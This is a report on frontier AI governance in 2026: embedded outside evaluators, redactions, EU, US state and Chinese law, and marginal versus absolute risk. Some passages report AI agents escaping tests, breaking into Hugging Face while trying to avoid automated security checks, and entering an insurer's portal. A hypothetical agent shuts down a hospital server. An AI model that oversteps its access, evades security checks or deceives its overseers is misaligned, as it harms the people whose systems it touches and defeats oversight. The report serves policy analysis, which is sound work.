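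In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish what it finds.

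In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give less access than that. Apollo has the longest published term, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro reports that Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

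Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased OpenAI model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests and safety cases. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

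Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this is the restriction most likely to matter. Most of the 2026 agent incidents happened before release, the stage the public will learn least about. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, which helps the board challenge executives, but this gives outsiders no way to know whether it does.

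Apollo's staff can speak freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

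Time limits how much even a well-placed evaluator can check. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers admitted both points in their own report.

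### What a company may black out

An evaluator who is free to reach any conclusion may still be unable to show the evidence for it. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI graded had promised in its framework not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides some protection against such interference. According to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can use what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that.

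The effect of redactions varies widely across METR's work. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November study mattered much more. In its summary of that study, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

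METR's review of the August risk report shows why access to the unredacted version matters. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this. The understatement made it harder for outsiders to see how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, although it did not hide a danger that METR thought intolerable.

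McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to hide research methods. But Anthropic's redactions also restricted what METR could publish about estimates of how fast research is going. The argument is weaker there, because a rival could learn much less from those estimates and the public needs them to judge the company's claims.

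Reviewers can still change what a company writes. After METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, although they give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has no contract to lose, but an evaluator that angers a company could lose its access and then have little to report.

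Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions stop readers from judging its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, and must approve the reviewers. A model becomes highly capable by crossing the automated-research threshold, and in November there was confusion over which model, if any, had done so. It was therefore also unclear whether the next report must have an outside reviewer.

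### When other companies build on the model

Shared responsibility is even harder to manage when it is spread across different companies. Suppose the developer in our example sells access to its model to a software company, which builds an agent to maintain computer networks. A hospital installs the agent. While trying to speed up a slow network, the agent shuts down the server that holds patients' drug records.

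| Company | What it is best placed to know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's test results and known weaknesses | Training, filters and who has an account |
| Software company | The tools and instructions it gave the agent | What the agent may do without asking |
| Hospital | Which systems patients depend on | Which systems the agent can reach, and the backups |

The developer had tested the model without these tools. The software company assumed that the model would ask before shutting down a server, and the hospital assumed that somebody had tested the agent in a hospital. These assumptions were plausible enough to go unchecked. The simplest way to divide the risk is to make each company responsible for what it can change, but then none of them would be responsible for the risk of combining an untested tool with a vital server.

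Each organisation also sees a different amount of the risk. If 500 hospitals installed the same agent, one weakness could shut down drug records in all of them within days. Each hospital would record only its own outage in its register, and the developer might see only one customer making a great many requests. The software company is best placed to notice the common cause, but it is the least likely of the three to have a catastrophic risk on its register.

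The boundary becomes less clear if the software company also retrains the model. As a rough rule, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so a company could remove one of the main safeguards without becoming the provider under that rule. The original developer might not know, particularly if it had published the model's weights.

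Even when no one retrains the model, several companies can share responsibility for a single safeguard. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, so one company may check who the customer is while another trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Both may overlook a suspicious customer who makes an ordinary-looking request, or an ordinary customer who makes a suspicious one. They would have to share information to see the whole pattern, but customers have good reasons to want their data kept private.

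Contracts are the main way to close these gaps. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy. But Anthropic does not define "major", so a contract with a small software company might not be reviewed even if that company's agent ends up in 500 hospitals. A useful contract for the invented agent would list the tools the developer tested with the model, require the software company to retest after adding others, and name the person at each company who can switch the agent off. It would also set a deadline for passing on news of an incident.

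The hospital would still need to know enough to judge the risk it was accepting. It cannot repeat the developer's tests, and the public report on the model may omit the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's staff could compare Anthropic's public report with the private version, but a hospital that buys an agent from a software company will usually see only the public report.

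## What do laws require developers to write down, report and do?

Regulators can increasingly demand to see a developer's private risk report, though a hospital that buys the developer's AI agent cannot. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned much of what developers once promised voluntarily into legal duties. Such laws can impose three kinds of duty. A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish information or send it to the authorities. A duty to follow its own framework makes the developer liable for breaking the promises it wrote there. A duty to keep risk below a stated level would make it liable for exceeding that level, even if it had followed its procedures. Legislators have mostly imposed the first two kinds and left companies to decide the level of risk.

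### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with systemic risk. The legal definition covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so the Act adds a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk.

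The count is cumulative, so a developer that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then used another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve it would cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* says the developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well before a training run, so the notice can arrive before the model exists.

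A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

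Developers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act sets out these duties briefly, and the details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and companies can choose to sign. Neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, but together they are the most authoritative interpretation of the law until a court rules on it.

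### What signatories of the Code of Practice agree to do

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include concentration of power and threats to economic security and public mental health. Developers' frameworks seldom cover these examples. But the developer decides whether its model poses any of these additional risks on a systemic scale.

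For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, models how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate does not have to be a number. The chapter's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A developer can therefore meet this requirement with the kind of matrix that ranks extreme risks badly.

The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how using them keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It also forecasts when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. This comes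 close to requiring signatories to keep risk below a level they set themselves.

The decision must include a safety margin for three uncertainties: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may get round the safeguards. The chapter does not set the size of the margin. A signatory that planned for twice the loss it expected, as in the cybercrime example, would have to describe this margin in its report to the AI Office, but could not use the chapter to check whether a factor of two was enough.

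That report, the Model Report, is due by the time the model goes on sale, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. It explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also contains test results, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so European officials can see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published study. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

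The report must include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model behaved alarmingly in 2% of attempts, five random samples would miss it about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The AI Office can ask for more, and with 150 samples it would have about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

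The chapter also divides responsibility into four roles. A committee of the board oversees risk management. The executives who run research and products own the risks. Another executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors them. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, tell the board whether the system works. Companies that adopt this division in full, which is close to the three lines of defence in banking, can presume that they have met the requirement. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded did not mention internal audit.

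Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

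The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then provides updates at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government that its agent had entered a public insurer's portal. If the insurer had been European, OpenAI would have missed the five-day deadline with the same delay, unless it could argue that access to aggregate statistics was not a serious breach. That deadline is for reporting to regulators. The chapter has no deadline for warning the victim, who may be the only one able to close the gap in its own defences.

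### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. Companies that sell models in Europe without signing the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

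The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", and that it will use these powers where dialogue is not enough.

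Within the month, the European Commission had used its power to demand information. By 26 August, more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

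The Commission then approached OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's break-ins, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This seriously limits any reporting duty that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident.

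In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The main legal difficulty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, is that the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the break-ins reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption applies, the Act will be weakest during research, the stage where most of the known incidents of 2026 began.

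The AI Office also has few staff for its workload. In the months before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. The office can also learn from complaints, which companies that build on someone else's model have a legal right to make. The software company that sold the hospital its agent could complain if the model's developer had withheld information that the Act entitles the company to.

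### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has no such prohibition. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)).

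California's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European presumption but below California's threshold.

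| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish each new model's intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators |
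| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | All frontier developers | No retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation; large developers also need an anonymous channel |

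The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, secures its models' weights and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law specifies these topics but lets the company decide its approach to each, so a developer with high thresholds and weak safeguards can comply if it describes them honestly.

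The duty on internal use is unusual, because most product law applies only once a company sells something. Under this duty, California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of companies' own assessments, so it could learn of a risk months before release. But a company that misjudged its sandbox would repeat the mistake in its summary.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A critical safety incident involves death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' attempts to avoid automated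 security checks counted as this kind of deception. In Europe, reporting would depend on whether the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, which is much easier to determine.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

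Only California's attorney general can enforce the penalties on large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) and the law's text. The maximum is $1 million per violation for missing or false documents, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the published framework. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company may fear a public finding that it broke its commitments more than the fine. Still, a penalty of this size would not by itself make a rich company delay a profitable launch.

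### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was tougher than California's law. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

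The size tests now match California's as well. The Act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It still differs from California's law in two important ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can also write rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The office could therefore make vague requirements more specific without waiting for another statute.

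The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This is the first such requirement in the country (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so no audit under it has taken place yet.

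*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. An audit could show Illinois that a company had failed to run a filter it promised in its framework, but not whether the filter was strong enough.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Since developers sell the same models everywhere, the state laws come close to a national standard. That standard is fragile because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

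### Federal orders, export controls and draft bills

Congress has passed no equivalent law. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a day before OpenAI proposed its own federal framework on 2 June 2026. The order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not require a licence.

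On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October, argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice. This power is stronger than any in the state laws, but the government has not published a risk threshold that developers could aim to stay below or courts could use to review its decisions.

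Several proposals would clarify federal powers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, has provisions on transparency, independent evaluation and reporting (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Anthropic (2026) had recommended in June that federal rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. In October the company published a draft bill that would let a court suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of a kind listed in the bill.

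A court order would limit risk itself, since a company could lose the right to offer its model even if it had followed its framework perfectly. But the order would be for emergencies. If a model had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic, the risk would be far above what nuclear regulators tolerate, but a judge might not consider the threat imminent.

### China's framework

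China has addressed AI risk through standards and administrative filing. Its national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. The framework sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The risks it covers include loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It also proposes grading risks by a system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use. Computing power alone would therefore not determine a model's grade, and a less capable system used in millions of homes could rank above a more capable one in a laboratory.

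The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China's binding rules are older and mostly concern content. Under measures from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical document that the standards committee issued in 2024 sets thresholds for the assessment: at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

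Unlike the Western laws, China's rules thus set a pass mark that companies did not write for themselves. But the forbidden content includes political speech, and the pass mark measures the model's answers rather than the harm they lead to. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a nerve agent, because one useful answer could be enough.

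### Which laws contain which duties

| Law or document | Disclose | Follow one's own framework | Keep risk below a stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, mostly to the AI Office | Yes, for signatories | Partly: signatories may proceed only if risks are acceptable by their own criteria |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, for large developers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027 | From 2027, for large developers | No; the final version dropped a ban on unreasonable risk |
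| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | Partly from 2027, fully from 2028 | From 2028, with a yearly audit | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary access before release | No | No |
| China's framework 2.0 | Guidance only | No | No; separate rules set pass marks for content |

A company could obey every law in the table and still expose the public to a risk that most people would refuse. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned unreasonable risk. New York enacted such a ban in December 2025 but removed it by amendment in March 2026, before it took effect. The word "unreasonable" doesn't set a numerical limit either, but the bans would have let a court decide that a company's standard was too low.

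### Should companies write the standards they are judged by?

Critics object that these laws let companies write the standards regulators judge them by. The companies do not really dispute this. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". None of the company frameworks that SaferAI graded scored above 34%.

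Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks can reward vague wording. The invented developer replaced its promise to "intervene where appropriate" with a rule that an engineer must stop a test within five minutes of an alarm. If the engineer took seven minutes, an auditor in Illinois would record a breach of the new rule, but could not have found a breach of the original promise. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to go back to the old wording. California's ban on misleading statements does not prevent this, because a vague promise can be honest.

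The usual objection to fixed rules is that they would soon be out of date, and the history of compute thresholds supports it. The AI Act's recitals call for adjusting the 10²⁵ figure as methods improve. Anthropic now suggests that capability thresholds may have to replace compute thresholds, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

The Code of Practice sets its standard at the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. The standard therefore rises as research advances, and a company cannot defend a weak method by saying that its rivals use it too. The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, which leaves less room for wording like "where appropriate".

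This reply is convincing about methods but much less so about the level of risk. A legal limit on the risk of death to the public does not go out of date when engineers change their designs, and Britain's limits for nuclear power have lasted since 1988. Legislators could likewise set a limit for AI and leave the tests and safeguards to the companies. The main obstacle is that estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a prosecutor could seldom prove that a company had exceeded the limit.

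A regulator can partly overcome this obstacle by making the company justify its criteria. European signatories must do so to the AI Office, which can ask for evidence, test the model itself and require stronger safeguards if it is not satisfied. California's attorney general can punish a false statement or a broken promise, but has no power under SB 53 to reject a standard for being too low. The European arrangement is better as written, though the AI Office has not yet publicly rejected any developer's decision to accept a risk.

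## Can limits on single companies contain a risk that many create?

Europe's AI Office examines developers one at a time, and each developer sets limits for its own models, but the public faces the combined risk from all of them. Suppose six developers each accept a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then about 5.9% a year and 45% over ten years:

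1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

All six developers would have kept to their limits. To bring the combined chance down to 1% a year, each could accept only about 0.17%, and every new developer would shrink that share. Aviation officials had an overall limit to divide among kinds of failure, but nobody has set one for AI.

### When one developer's risk depends on another's

Real developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. If all six relied on a training method that failed either for everyone or for no one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1% a year and about 10% over ten years. A shared cause made layers of safeguards much weaker because a dangerous request has to get past every layer. Here it lowers the risk, because one developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe and failures that coincide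 leave more years without any. However, if the shared method did fail, it would cause six catastrophes at once.

Competition raises the joint chance. If haste doubled each developer's annual chance to 2%, the joint chance would be 11% a year and 70% over ten years. The joint chance also depends heavily on the least careful company. With five developers at 0.1% and one at 5%, it is about 5.5% a year, and it would still be 5% if the other five became perfectly safe.

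Models can also make one another more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) warns that models that escape their developers' control might exchange code and strategies with one another. A limit that each company calculates for its own models does not account for this.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a system poses, whatever other systems do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, so it can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. In the invented cybercrime example, the model raised victims' yearly losses from $400 million to $960 million. Suppose a second company now releases a slightly better model, and criminals using it would cause $970 million in yearly losses. The second model adds $570 million compared with a world without AI, but only $10 million compared with a world that already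 has the first model.

Developers use several baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Comparing with competitors is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival's planes had killed more people.

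Yet by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI attached the most conditions. It could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two companies' models could each enable such a scenario, neither would count as critical.

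Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a case about asbestos. A worker has been exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the death.

### How small increases add up

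Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. Each release then looks modest, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

After 24 releases it is nearly ten times the original level. That many releases could happen quickly, since Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

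Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, identify a moving baseline as the cause. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, so it stays fixed. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with each release. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. With post-AI baselines, every model can seem safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Raman and colleagues likewise warn of exponential growth in risk, and object particularly when a company justifies releasing a model's weights by comparing them with weights it has already released.

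Alaga and Chen want developers to specify their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Specifying a baseline takes almost no effort, but preparing to reduce the total risk is much harder because no single company is responsible for all of it, and a developer may reasonably ask why it should be the one to cut back.

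### When the comparison is fair

There is a good argument for taking rivals into account. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's unguarded model, a stricter filter costs money and annoys honest customers without protecting anybody. Differences in risk are also easier to estimate than the absolute chance of an event that has never happened. Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but criticise using competitors as the baseline.

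For misuse, they argue, the comparison holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The company must also establish that the rival's model is as capable and less protected, which is difficult because rivals keep some safeguards secret. In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

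The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, where one company's failure does not replace another's. If one of the six developers stopped work and nothing else changed, the joint chance would fall from 5.9% to 4.9% a year. That developer's marginal risk is therefore almost equal to its absolute risk of 1%. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second laboratory with equally poor security would nearly double the danger and would not excuse the first.

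### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become the main test case for whether a company should limit its absolute risk regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

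The policy always had an exception, which Anthropic widened in October 2024. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic would add little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The wider exception was in a footnote, as GovAI points out, so many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

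### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now has one list of measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The first list includes its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously been expected to need for more capable models, is now only on the second. Anthropic writes of the measures on the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

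GovAI describes the effect as a change of starting point. Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if rivals did not have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An outsider who cannot tell what rivals are doing should therefore expect weaker safeguards than before.

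Three commitments in version 3.0 still depend on competitors. In the first two rows, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
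| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no rule for a strong competitor with worse safeguards when neither company has a significant lead, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely situation. The second commitment is also fragile because a single careless competitor cancels it. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five could make it would be only about 33% (0.8⁵).

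Anthropic made a new commitment to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry's risk is high, it must also explain what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons

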